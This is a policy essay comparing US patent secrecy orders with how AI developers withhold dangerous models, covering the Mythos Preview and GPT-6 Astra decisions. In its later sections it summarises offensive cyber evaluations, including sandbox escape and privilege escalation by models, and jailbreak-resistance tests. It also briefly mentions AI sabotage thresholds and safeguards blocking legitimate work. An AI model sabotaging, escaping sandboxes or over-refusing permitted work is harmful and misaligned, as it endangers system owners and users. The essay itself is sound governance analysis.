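# Governing withheld AI capabilities: what patent secrecy orders teach

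## Secrecy orders on inventions and unreleased AI models

A secrecy order is a United States government order that blocks the publication and grant of a patent application and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. Congress set up the modern system in 1940, and more than 6,000 orders are in force. In 2026, similar withholding has become prominent in artificial intelligence. Companies have trained models that can find serious flaws in widely used software, judged the models too dangerous for general release, and limited access to their own staff and a small number of approved organisations. Few settled rules govern this practice, but patent officials have more than eighty years of experience in deciding what to keep secret, recording and reviewing those decisions, and ending the secrecy.

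### The patent bargain

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly on an invention in exchange for making public how it works. Keller (2026) writes in *Every Patent Is a Spy Report* that the patent system has rested on this exchange for more than two centuries. US law requires a description detailed enough for a person of ordinary skill in the field to make and use the invention, as Nestor (2026) explains in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, a law review article on secrecy orders.

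The monopoly lets a firm earn back what it spent on research, and the published description benefits everyone else. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, the economist Gross (2022) lists three of these benefits: the description shows competitors what the patent covers, gives later inventors something to build on, and enables others to make the product once the patent has expired. A foreign army can also use the description, which is why governments sometimes want to prevent its publication.

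While a secrecy order is in force, the United States Patent and Trademark Office neither publishes the application nor issues a patent, according to its notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025). The order therefore suspends both the public disclosure and the monopoly that a patent normally provides. The inventor also may not describe the invention elsewhere or apply for a patent abroad without permission.

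The patent office normally keeps examining an application under a secrecy order up to the point of granting a patent, and a patent can still follow after rescission, the formal lifting of the order. In the meantime, the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* lets the owner of an otherwise acceptable application claim compensation from the agency that requested the order. The owner may also be able to use the invention inside the firm, which Gross describes as the only commercial opportunity left when an order closes the market.

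### The US programme since the First World War

The first US secrecy orders date from the First World War. Congress revived the programme on 1 July 1940, after the fall of France, and the patent office issued about 11,200 wartime orders, roughly one for every 25 patents filed, on subjects including radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. Those orders had no expiry date. Gross recounts that Casper Ooms, the new commissioner of patents, called the agencies together on 30 August 1945. They had 90 days to list the inventions they still wanted secret, and the office lifted all the other orders on 30 November. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, most of them on nuclear energy. The power to issue orders was still a wartime one, however, and by 1951 a peace treaty with Japan was close. Nestor notes that the treaty would automatically have opened the applications then under order.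 Congress responded with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which extended the power into peacetime. The Act also added a right of appeal and a one-year term, which the sponsoring agency (the defence or other agency that asked for the order) can renew.

The Act still applies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, a table of patent office figures, lists 6,471 orders in force at the end of September 2024. *Your patent sucks*, a later talk by a patent attorney (Hansen, 2026), gives a total of 6,543 without a source. New orders are rare relative to applications, which numbered about 475,233 in fiscal year 2025, according to USPTO testimony to Congress (2026). By Gross's figures, the office ordered about one in 5,000 applications secret between 2005 and 2015, though the rate has risen since. The total is large because orders last for years and accumulate.

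Most secrecy orders fall on inventions by government employees or contractors. An order on a private inventor's application, in which the government has no property interest, is called a John Doe order. Nestor calculates an average of 15 new John Doe orders a year over five years. The inventions they cover are the nearest counterpart to an AI model that a company has built with private money. These orders also have the weakest legal footing. The Federation of American Scientists calls them constitutionally suspect because they involve prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication, which US courts allow only in narrow cases.

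### What an AI company can withhold

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI developer, announced that it would not offer its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. The announcement was in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Mythos Preview was a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at the time. In tests it had found and exploited, on its own, previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic reasoned that both attackers and defenders could use this skill, so it gave access only to partner organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work.

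"Unreleased" is an imprecise term for such a model, because a company can decide separately whether to withhold the weights, public access, the training method or a finding made with the model.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a copy of them is enough to run it. Anyone can pay to use Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, but its weights stay private. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that customers reach the model by subscription or through a programming interface. They never hold a copy, so Anthropic can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the developer gives up those controls and cannot recall the copies.

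Anthropic withheld access to Mythos Preview from everyone outside the company except its partners and testers. A developer can also withhold only certain uses of a model and give the public the rest. In June Anthropic followed Mythos Preview with two models on the same base, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fable 5 went to the public with conservative safeguards. Mythos 5, which lacks those restrictions in areas such as cybersecurity, went to a small group of partners. OpenAI announced a similar arrangement for its Astra model in September. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that the company would release the model broadly but at first limit its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers.

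The training method consists of the model's design, the data and the procedure used to train the model on that data. The public can use Fable 5, yet *Behold Mythos!* lists its size, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. The method is the part of an AI system that most resembles the content of a patent application, since it would tell a skilled reader how to build the system. Companies also have a commercial reason to hide it from competitors, and outsiders often can't tell that motive from concern about safety.

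A finding is a discovery made with a model, and it can circulate without the model. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, describes two new attacks on cryptographic algorithms that the company's researchers found with Mythos Preview, a model the public could not use. Conversely, a company could sell access to a model while keeping secret a weakness found with it. A withheld finding is closer than a withheld model to the traditional subject of a secrecy order, because it may fit on a few pages and a reader who understands it may need nothing more from the company.

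The four decisions are separate, but their consequences can overlap. Anyone who obtains the weights also has access to the model, with or without the company's permission, and can run it without the company's filters. Publishing the method gives other developers part of what they need to train a similar model, although they still need computing power and data. Publishing a finding does not release the weights or the method, or change the access rules.

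### Where a model differs from an invention

A patent application reaches the government because the inventor files it. Gross considers it possible that firms that fear a secrecy order will avoid the patent office and rely on trade secrecy. Under the U.S. Code, the patent office shows defence agencies any private application whose publication might harm national security, and if an agency concludes that it would, the commissioner must issue a secrecy order. A company that trains a frontier model files no such application. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government organisations, but decided on its own to offer the model only to partners. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the control of frontier AI, finds no single centre of control in the field and looks instead to several partly independent centres, each with its own means of control. It therefore remains open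 who should decide that a model stays unreleased, and whether anyone outside the company could overrule that decision.

An application also describes one invention, so a reviewer can ask how an enemy would use it, though the answer may be unclear. Nestor quotes a British brigadier general who observed, after the Treaty of Versailles, that the dynamite used to blast a quarry is just as useful to an army engineer. A general-purpose model is much harder to assess. Mythos Preview was far ahead of Anthropic's earlier models in software engineering, reasoning and research assistance as well as in cybersecurity. The decision to withhold it rested largely on its cybersecurity skills, but it kept the other abilities from the public too. An estimate of what the public loses through secrecy should therefore include uses unrelated to the danger.

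The full description of an invention is on file before anyone orders it secret, and each agency official who inspects a private application signs a dated acknowledgment that is kept in the same file. People can barely read model weights, however, so the record of a withheld model consists largely of what the developer chooses to test and write down. Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages for Mythos Preview, its first for a model without general commercial release. Other developers need not disclose as much. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that legal obligations apply mainly when a company releases a system to outsiders, and that companies have to disclose little about internal development and use. The existence of a patent file partly settles what must be recorded about an invention and who can read it, but both questions remain largely open for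 withheld models.

Internal use makes those questions more pressing. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) write in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use highly capable models in-house to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that a model in internal use generates none of the user reports, press coverage, independent analysis or scrutiny from competitors that a product on the market does.

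Internal use also affects how much secrecy costs. A manufacturer often finds that using a secret invention in its own plant is a poor substitute for selling it, but a model that helps an AI developer build the next one may be very valuable in-house. The developer gives up some income from the public but keeps a research tool that its competitors may lack, so it may profit from its own decision to keep the model secret.

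Outside war and declared national emergency, a secrecy order lapses after a year unless the sponsoring agency affirms that the national interest still requires it. A company's decision to withhold a model has no set term, and it can end in part. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly this happened, since less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The less restricted version stayed closed, and in September its successor, Mythos 5.1, was still available only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). An invention under a secrecy order is the same invention a year later, whereas a developer keeps adding safeguards to a model and replacing it with new versions. That makes it hard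 to say when the withholding of a model has ended, or when someone should review it.

Whether secrecy holds depends partly on whom it binds. A secrecy order binds the inventor and others who know of the invention, under threat of fines, prison and loss of the patent. It does not bind an engineer in another country who arrives at the same idea independently. A company's decision not to release a model binds the company and, through contracts, its partners. *Who Can Say No?* notes that even an agreement among the frontier laboratories would not bind other developers. A spy can steal an invention by reading the application, but has to copy the weights to steal a model. A competitor whose own training produces a model with the same abilities does not need to steal anything.

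## How an invention is ordered secret

A secrecy order on a private invention starts when a patent office official reads the application and suspects that a foreign power could use the invention. Specialists at military and other agencies then judge whether the suspicion is right, and one agency's yes is enough for an order. The process has worked this way since the Second World War, although the tests, paperwork and number of orders have changed considerably.

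### The wartime route

During the war a new application went first to one of 65 examining divisions, each led by a primary examiner and devoted to one subject. Gross reconstructs the next steps from agency records. If the primary examiner thought that an application related to national defence, it went to a special unit, later named the Patent Office War Division. Technical staff from four agencies assessed it there: the War Department (through a joint Army and Navy board), the War Production Board, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, and the Petroleum Administration for War. Each evaluator recorded a view on a form that circulated with the application. As soon as one of them recommended secrecy, the patent office issued a secrecy order and stopped examining the application.

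The inventor then received a standard letter that forbade disclosure without permission, set out the penalties and suggested offering the invention to the government. It mentioned no means of appeal. At first the only penalty was loss of the patent. In 1941 Congress added a fine of up to $10,000 and up to two years in prison. It also barred anyone from seeking a foreign patent on a US invention without consent, even if no secrecy order covered the invention. Under the original law, an inventor could file abroad first and so disclose the invention before it could be ordered secret.

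Under the one-in-four rule, the most cautious reviewer decided the case. If each of four reviewers independently flagged one harmless application in twenty by mistake, together they would stop nearly one in five. The rule also made reviewers less likely to miss a dangerous invention, which is presumably why wartime officials accepted it. The office lifted an order only after all four agencies agreed.

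The agencies had no explicit standard for secrecy. One reviewer at the War Production Board reported using two criteria: whether the invention had a direct bearing on the war effort, and whether the information could be useful to the enemy. Both criteria concern military value and leave out what American firms and engineers would lose by not reading the application.

However, reviewers often decided against secrecy. Gross finds roughly 19,000 applications that they formally evaluated and did not make secret, compared with about 11,200 secrecy orders. The share of evaluated applications ordered secret rose from around 25% in 1941 to 40% in 1945. Examiners may have become more selective about what they forwarded, or evaluators may have become more willing to order secrecy. The surviving memoranda contain no evidence that the standard changed.

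The overall rate was about one order for every 25 filings, but it varied widely by field. Between 1942 and 1944, the office made secret one in every three or four applications in computing and communications, a category that included radar. In the ten patent classes with the highest rates, more than half of applications were made secret at the height of the war. Those classes included cryptography, radar, nuclear reactions, synthetic rubber and catalytic cracking, a way of making fuel from crude oil. Most of these technologies had commercial as well as military uses.

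The evaluators seem to have been good at spotting important work. Later patents cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as the typical patent of the same class and year. However, citation counts measure an invention's importance to later inventors and are weak evidence of its danger. If the secret inventions were also the most useful, each order withheld more from other inventors than an order on an average application would have.

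Gross concludes that administrators generally avoided issuing orders without compelling reasons. The House Committee on Government Operations, in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), says instead that when officials were unsure whether an invention had a military use, they ordered it secret to be safe. The 19,000 refusals favour Gross's reading for most subjects, but radar was an exception. After the Allied military chiefs agreed in July 1943 to stop all public information about radar, the Army and Navy board drafted a letter asking for every application that mentioned it, including those that reviewers had already cleared and those whose orders the office had lifted.

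Agencies sometimes looked for particular inventors too. In December 1943 the Army's Signal Corps proposed to review all of the Teletype Corporation's patent applications on teletype machines, and named five people as the most probable inventors. By September 1945 the Army's code-breaking and communications security service was defining its fields of special interest, according to correspondence published by its eventual successor, the National Security Agency (NSA). The commissioner of patents was to send applications in those fields to the Army and Navy board, and peacetime screening grew out of lists like this one.

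### Two tests in one statute

Under current law, section 181 of title 35 of the U.S. Code, the test for secrecy depends on whether the government has a property interest in the invention. If it does, the head of the interested agency need only believe that publication "might" be detrimental to national security. The agency then notifies the commissioner of patents, who must issue a secrecy order.

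If the commissioner thinks that publishing a private invention "might" be detrimental, he or she shows the file to the defence agencies. The invention can be ordered secret only if one of those agencies reaches the stricter conclusion that publication "would" be detrimental. The eligible agencies are the military departments, the Department of Energy (which took over the role of the Atomic Energy Commission) and others designated by Congress or the president, such as the space agency NASA.

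Both tests rest on an agency head's opinion. The House committee judged this standard harder to check than the rule then used to classify government documents, which required that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage. Nobody above the agency reviewed the opinion, and the Defense Department had delegated the judgment to officials far down its ranks.

The committee used ship paint to show how much such opinions can vary. During the Second World War the Navy developed a copper-based paint that let its ships stay at sea for 18 months instead of about six. A Navy patent lawyer testified in 1950 that a patent application for the paint would deserve a secrecy order. Years later the Navy developed another paint that could keep hulls free of barnacles for up to five years. It advertised that paint for licensing, and none of its three patents on such compounds came under a secrecy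 order.

The lawyer said that anyone could have a barrel of the paint and still fail to copy it within a reasonable time, whereas the application contained "the complete story". Selling a product and publishing its method are therefore separate risks. A customer who can send requests to an AI model but has no copy of its weights is in roughly the same position as the person with the barrel.

### From the mailroom to the agencies

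The patent office's Licensing and Review staff, examiners with security clearances and technical training, screen every private application. *Administration of the Invention Secrecy Act in the Patent and Trademark Office* (1991) reports about 50 cleared examiners in the responsible group. They compared applications with the Patent Security Category Review List, which set out the technologies for which the defence agencies wanted to see applications. In 1991 the office was still using the January 1971 edition, which had 24 pages and 21 groups of technology, with five pages of later revisions. A list of militarily critical technologies, about 500 pages long, supplemented it.

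The 1971 edition is public, unlike its successors. Many entries are predictable, such as chemical warfare agents, but others are surprisingly broad. Nestor cites inflatable boats or rafts, noise devices for psychological warfare, and any weapons system whose components would bring about "a unique result or results". According to the Federation of American Scientists (2010), solar generators were subject to review if they were more than 20% efficient, a figure many ordinary rooftop panels now exceed. A numerical threshold makes screening quick and consistent, but someone has to revise it as the technology improves.

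An entry on the list leads only to a referral. The Armed Services Patent Advisory Board, an interservice body, received the applications on behalf of the military services, chose technical experts to read them and sent back recommendations. An assistant commissioner told the House committee that in fiscal 1979 the patent office received 107,409 applications and showed 4,829 of them to defence agencies. It issued 243 orders. Of these, 200 were on applications that arrived with security classification markings, mostly from government agencies and their contractors. The other 43 were on unmarked applications, about one for every 2,500 filings.

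Peacetime screeners referred far more applications than the agencies chose to keep secret. About one referral in twenty ended in a secrecy order, compared with a quarter or more of wartime evaluations. These figures are old, and the recent statistics that the Federation of American Scientists publishes don't include the number of referrals, so outsiders can't use them to tell how selective the screening is today.

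Screening also has to be quick. Under the regulations in USPTO's *Secrecy Orders* (2022), part of the manual for patent examiners, an applicant without a secrecy order has implied permission to file abroad six months after filing in the US. The office, however, will not publish an application under security review until six months after filing or three months after its referral to an agency, whichever is later. A new processing step slowed screening in 1979, and by January 1980 about 27,000 applications were waiting, a backlog of 64 working days. The office then suspended the step.

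Inventions made abroad are mostly exempt from this review, because the regulations keep them from the defence agencies. In 1991 the office treated an invention as foreign only if all its inventors were foreign, and it sent everything on atomic energy to the Department of Energy regardless of origin. The exemption for foreign inventions makes some sense, since a US order can do little about an idea that is already in another country.

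### What the patent office can refuse

Once an agency asks for a secrecy order, the patent office has almost nothing left to decide. The House committee wrote that the office "waits table" for the agencies, because it must impose the order on request and cannot remove it until told to. Patent officials can point out that an invention is already in print and try to talk the agency out of the request. When an application arrives with classification markings, they check that whoever applied them had the authority, but not whether the classification was justified.

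In 1980 the committee recommended that Congress consider letting the commissioner refuse a request, but the statute still reads "shall order", and it does not provide for a hearing before the order takes effect. The applicant learns of the decision afterwards and can then petition and appeal.

Until April 1980, the patent office's secrecy order form did not name the agency that had asked for the order, so an applicant might not learn who had made the decision. David Pelton Moore, an inventor and patent lawyer who had developed a rubber-based explosive, was under an order from March 1956 to April 1957, and by 1980 the government had still not told him which agency had requested it. The patent office explained that most recipients were government agencies or contractors and already knew.

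An agency can also ask the commissioner to seal an application, arguing that even examining it might jeopardise the national interest. The Defense Department had two applications under seal in 1980. Even patent examiners with security clearances could not see them, and Defense Department witnesses could not explain what an agency had to show to have an application sealed.

### Three types of order

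The restrictions depend on the type of order. The table shows the three types now in use, with the number of new orders in fiscal 2024 according to the Federation of American Scientists.

| Order | Used for | What the owner may still do | New orders, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, export control | Unclassified military or space technology under export controls | Make, sell and discuss the invention for legitimate business purposes; seek patents in listed allied countries | 145 |
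| Type 2, classified | Classified or classifiable information whose owner has a security agreement with the Defense Department | Share it with cleared people under the rules for classified material | 103 |
| Type 3, general | Inventions that fit neither of the other types, including classifiable ones whose owner has no such agreement | Tell nobody new without the commissioner's written consent, unless a permit comes with the order | 108 |

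The type 2 figure includes nine orders under security agreements with foreign governments. The type 3 figure includes six orders requested by agencies outside the Defense Department. The examiners' manual prescribes the general order for such requests.

A type 1 order is mild. *The Secrecy Order Program in the United States Patent & Trademark Office* (1991) explains that an owner who obeys the export rules has in effect obeyed the order. Production and sale can continue in the United States, and abroad with an export licence, as long as everyone involved knows about the order. The owner still gets no patent, so a competitor who independently develops the same product is free to sell it.

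The choice between a type 2 and a type 3 order depends on the owner as well as the invention. Under guidelines from 1986, a military reviewer first decided whether the information was classifiable and, if it was, checked whether the owner had a security agreement with the Defense Department. A contractor with an agreement received a type 2 order and could keep discussing the invention with cleared colleagues. An independent inventor with the same idea received a type 3 order and couldn't discuss it with anyone new. A person without a safe or a clearance can't follow the rules for classified material, so the strictest order tends to go to the people who know least about the system.

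Type 2 orders have caused their own problems. The 1991 description reports that agencies sometimes imposed one because the inventor's patent attorney had a security clearance, even though neither the inventor nor the owner took part in the defence security programme. The orders also stated a classification level without identifying the sensitive passages, so the recipient had to treat the whole application as classified.

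### What an order forbids

Every order covers the invention's subject matter as well as the application itself, so any other patent application that contains a significant part of that subject matter falls under the same order. The ban on new disclosures applies even to the owner's employees, unless they already knew of the invention. If a US citizen in the country knows of the invention, the owner must warn them about the order and the penalties. If a foreign national knows of it, the owner must not mention the order to them and must send the patent office their name and address and the date of the disclosure.

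The patent office also restricts its own handling of the application. Staff delete it from the office's electronic image files and keep it on paper, according to USPTO's *Handling of Applications under Secrecy Order and/or Bearing National Security Markings* (2022). Examiners with security clearances then assess it in a secure location, as USPTO's *Examination of Secrecy Order Cases* (2013) describes.

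An owner who needs to disclose the invention to someone can apply for a permit or a modification of the order. The petition must explain the purpose of the disclosure and give details of any security clearance the recipient is known to hold. To file abroad, the owner must list the countries and everyone who will handle the papers, and should vouch for those people's loyalty and integrity. Companies that repeatedly make the same kind of disclosure can ask for a general permit. Many type 3 orders come with a standing permission called Permit A, which relaxes the ban from the start.

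The patent office forwards these petitions to a defence agency, which decides them. USPTO's *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026) estimates that the office will receive 20 petitions a year for disclosure or modification and one for a general permit. That is very few for more than 6,000 orders, probably in part because most owners are government agencies or contractors, and type 1 and type 2 orders already allow much of the communication they need.

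The maximum criminal penalty is still the fine and prison term that Congress set in 1941. A Justice Department lawyer told the House committee in 1980 that the government had never prosecuted anyone under the criminal provision. The commissioner may also treat the patent application as abandoned if the inventor discloses the invention or files abroad without permission. For a large company, losing the patent could matter far more than the fine.

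### Who asked for the orders of 2024

The patent office imposed 356 new secrecy orders in fiscal 2024, nearly three times as many as the year before and almost eight times as many as in 2020. Based on USPTO filing figures, that is roughly one order for every 1,300 applications, still far below the wartime rate.

The Navy sponsored 168 of the orders and the Air Force 113. The Defense Technology Security Administration, the Pentagon office concerned with exports of sensitive technology, sponsored 46, up from two in 2023. These three account for 92% of the total. The Army sponsored 12, NASA and the military research agency DARPA five between them, the NSA two and the Department of Energy one. The remaining nine were of foreign origin.

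All three types of order became more common, but classified orders grew fastest, from eight in 2023 to 94 in 2024, excluding those under foreign agreements. The figures come without an explanation, but a rise in classified filings by the services and their contractors could explain the increase, as could a change in how the agencies process a backlog.

None of the 356 orders was a John Doe order, the kind imposed on a private inventor. The number of John Doe orders has fluctuated for years. The Federation of American Scientists reported 39 among 132 new orders in fiscal 2017 and 43 among 85 in fiscal 2018. From 2020 to 2024, the annual counts were 21, 29, 1, 25 and 0. Hansen gives the only figure for fiscal 2025, which is 18, without a source or a breakdown by agency.

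The count of zero John Doe cases for 2024 seems inconsistent with the 102 general orders that Defense Department agencies obtained that year. According to the 1991 description, general orders are reserved for inventions in which the government has no known property interest, which is also the definition of a John Doe case. Agencies may now use general orders for government-linked inventions too, or the office may have changed how it counts private inventors. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the John Doe count is an unreliable measure of how often the government imposes secrecy on people outside its own programmes.

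### Who speaks for publication

The procedure has several advantages for finding dangerous inventions. Filing an application triggers the review, so the government doesn't have to rely on inventors to report dangers or on agencies happening to hear of them. People who understand the technology read the application, first at the patent office and then at the agency. The range of orders also lets officials block an export without closing the domestic market, as they did with 145 of the new orders in 2024.

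No one in the process has the job of arguing for publication. The patent office would be the natural candidate, because publishing inventions is a large part of its work, but it has no power to refuse an order. The inventor has an interest in disclosure but is involved only after the decision. Competitors, researchers and customers who might have used the invention don't know that it exists. The statutory test covers only harm, so an agency that finds publication detrimental to national security need not ask whether the benefits would be greater.

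A conscientious reviewer can still ask informally about an invention's civilian value. In October 1945 John Batchelor, who worked at the MIT Radiation Laboratory, advised the Office of Scientific Research and Development on whether to keep secret a coating that hid objects from radar. Otto Halpern, one of the inventors, had told him that the commercial rights were valuable but could not say exactly how. Batchelor recommended continued secrecy, citing the coating's military importance, Germany's failure to match it and the lack of immediate commercial significance. Halpern had to prove the coating's civilian value to the same official who was making the case for secrecy, and he could not show it to customers who might have helped him do so.

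## Who decides today that an AI model stays unreleased

The executives who decide whether to release an AI model are also responsible for their company's income, so the pressure mostly favours release, whereas no one in the secrecy-order process argues for publication. Three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have each published a safety framework, a set of rules that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards or to non-release. Each company writes its own framework, judges its own models under it and can amend it.

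### What the company rules require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, lists four capability thresholds, none of which is for cyberattacks. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model would cross one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons of catastrophic potential, and the other if it could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to design a new one. Another threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly commit sabotage with lasting, catastrophic effects. The last covers automated research. A model would cross it if it could do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost (within a factor of five), or if automation seemed to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

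A developer can still sell a model that crosses a threshold. Anthropic commits to safeguards, such as filtering dangerous requests and protecting the model weights from theft. It also recommends a higher standard for the whole industry, under which a developer should have a strong argument that its model will not make customers or thieves significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet this standard itself, because whether it does may depend on what its competitors do.

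The first version of the policy, from 2023, was firmer. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. A rewrite in February 2026 replaced that promise with narrower ones. Anthropic now commits to delaying a model past the automated-research threshold only if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all competitors with such models can show that they have catastrophic risk under control and Anthropic cannot yet do the same.

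Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. This argument depends on what competitors would do, which Anthropic often cannot know, and every developer can use the same argument to justify going ahead. Anthropic has added one check, which requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors, to approve the risk assessment if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision to proceed.

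The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two levels of capability. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capability as the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as the ability to open unprecedented new ones. A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys it. A Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

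Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated on 17 April, also starts from levels of dangerous capability. According to ConductAtlas' summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, the company then prepares safeguards and writes a safety case, an argument that it has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body must approve the safety case before the model becomes generally available.

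All three frameworks let a company release a dangerous model if it considers its safeguards good enough. The patent office has no comparable option, because it can't control how readers use a description after publication. A developer that keeps the weights private can refuse requests and close accounts, so it can reasonably offer a dangerous model in restricted form. The decision depends on how well the safeguards work, and much of the evidence on that comes from the company that hopes to sell the model.

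### Who signs and who can object

At Anthropic, internal specialists assess the risks and draft a report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models it covers. The policy contains no rule for a disagreement between them. The board and the trust learn of the decision afterwards, except where the comparison with competitors is important.

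Outside reviewers also get involved after the executives have decided. Anthropic has to send them the report only if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information, or if the trust requests a review. It sends the report within a week of sending it to the board, and asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. They can criticise a release, but the policy doesn't let them stop one. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, though not whether its decisions were right.

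At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews a model's safeguards and can recommend release, further testing or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. At Google DeepMind, a Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026). A separate council includes senior managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the framework's new governance section thin and objected that Google still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

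At OpenAI, safety specialists advise, but the leadership can release a model despite their objections. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more power, deciding jointly with the chief executive, but is still a company employee. These arrangements make a company less likely to withhold a harmless model and more likely to release a dangerous one. Wartime patent review had the opposite tendency, because a single cautious agency could have an invention made secret.

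Under the secrecy statute, officials consider only whether publication would do harm. The company rules are broader in one respect, because Anthropic must explain in its reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. However, its executives have a financial interest in concluding that they do.

### The decision on Mythos Preview

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, mainly because of the model's hacking skills, but nothing in the company's policy required this. An earlier version of the policy, 3.1, was in force at the time, but the changes Anthropic has listed since neither removed a cyber threshold nor changed who decides.

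Anthropic withheld the model at its own discretion. Five days before the announcement, it had clarified that it remained free to take measures such as pausing development whenever it thought fit (Anthropic 2026, version history). The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer presumably made the decision, since they make deployment decisions under the policy, but the policy's procedure does not clearly cover a danger that the policy does not list.

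Outside tests supported Anthropic's account of the model's abilities. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. The first version tested completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer one in 6 of 10, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version also broke into a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

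OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as the first version. It scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, as gentic.news reported. It also completed the attack on the company network in two or three of ten attempts, depending on the account. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 as a product. The exercises may not have measured differences that mattered to Anthropic, such as how well each model attacks widely used software. Even so, the two companies made opposite decisions about models with similar test results, and no outside body was responsible for asking which company was right.

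Anthropic also chose which partner organisations could use Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It had outlined such an arrangement in October 2024, in non-binding plans to adjust its safeguards for vetted partners. Anthropic named two criteria then, the partner's overall trustworthiness and the benefit of the intended use.

Under a general secrecy order, a defence agency decides who else may learn of the invention, whereas under Project Glasswing, Anthropic both restricted its model and granted the exceptions. This is quicker, and Anthropic probably knew more about its model than any agency did. But it meant a private company decided which organisations could use one of the best tools available to look for flaws in their software, and which had to wait.

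### The release of a "Critical" model

OpenAI's framework covers cyberattacks, and the company released a model that it had placed at the highest level, Critical. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing, and it announced this the next day. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

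OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for the Critical level, either of which is enough. One is that, without human help, a model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks. The other is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

Some of the evidence for the rating was stronger than the rest. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different one and succeeded with that. OpenAI therefore tested Astra on 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better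 on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two flaws that no one had reported.

Company experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system. It built an attack that, when the browser opened a web page, escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user full control.

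Irregular, a security firm that also tested the model, was more reserved. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, concludes that offensive use could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but that the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The rating therefore depends partly on which targets count as hardened, and OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation.

The company then judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough for release. It had trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, added classifiers that look for misuse, and made Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts the company considered risky. In tests with prompts written to get around the refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still succeeded, so the release also relied on the other safeguards.

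OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use its model for advanced cybersecurity work, and planned to extend this access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It blocked those uses for everyone else. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model went to a limited set of organisations on the first day and was due to reach paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers within days. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to security.

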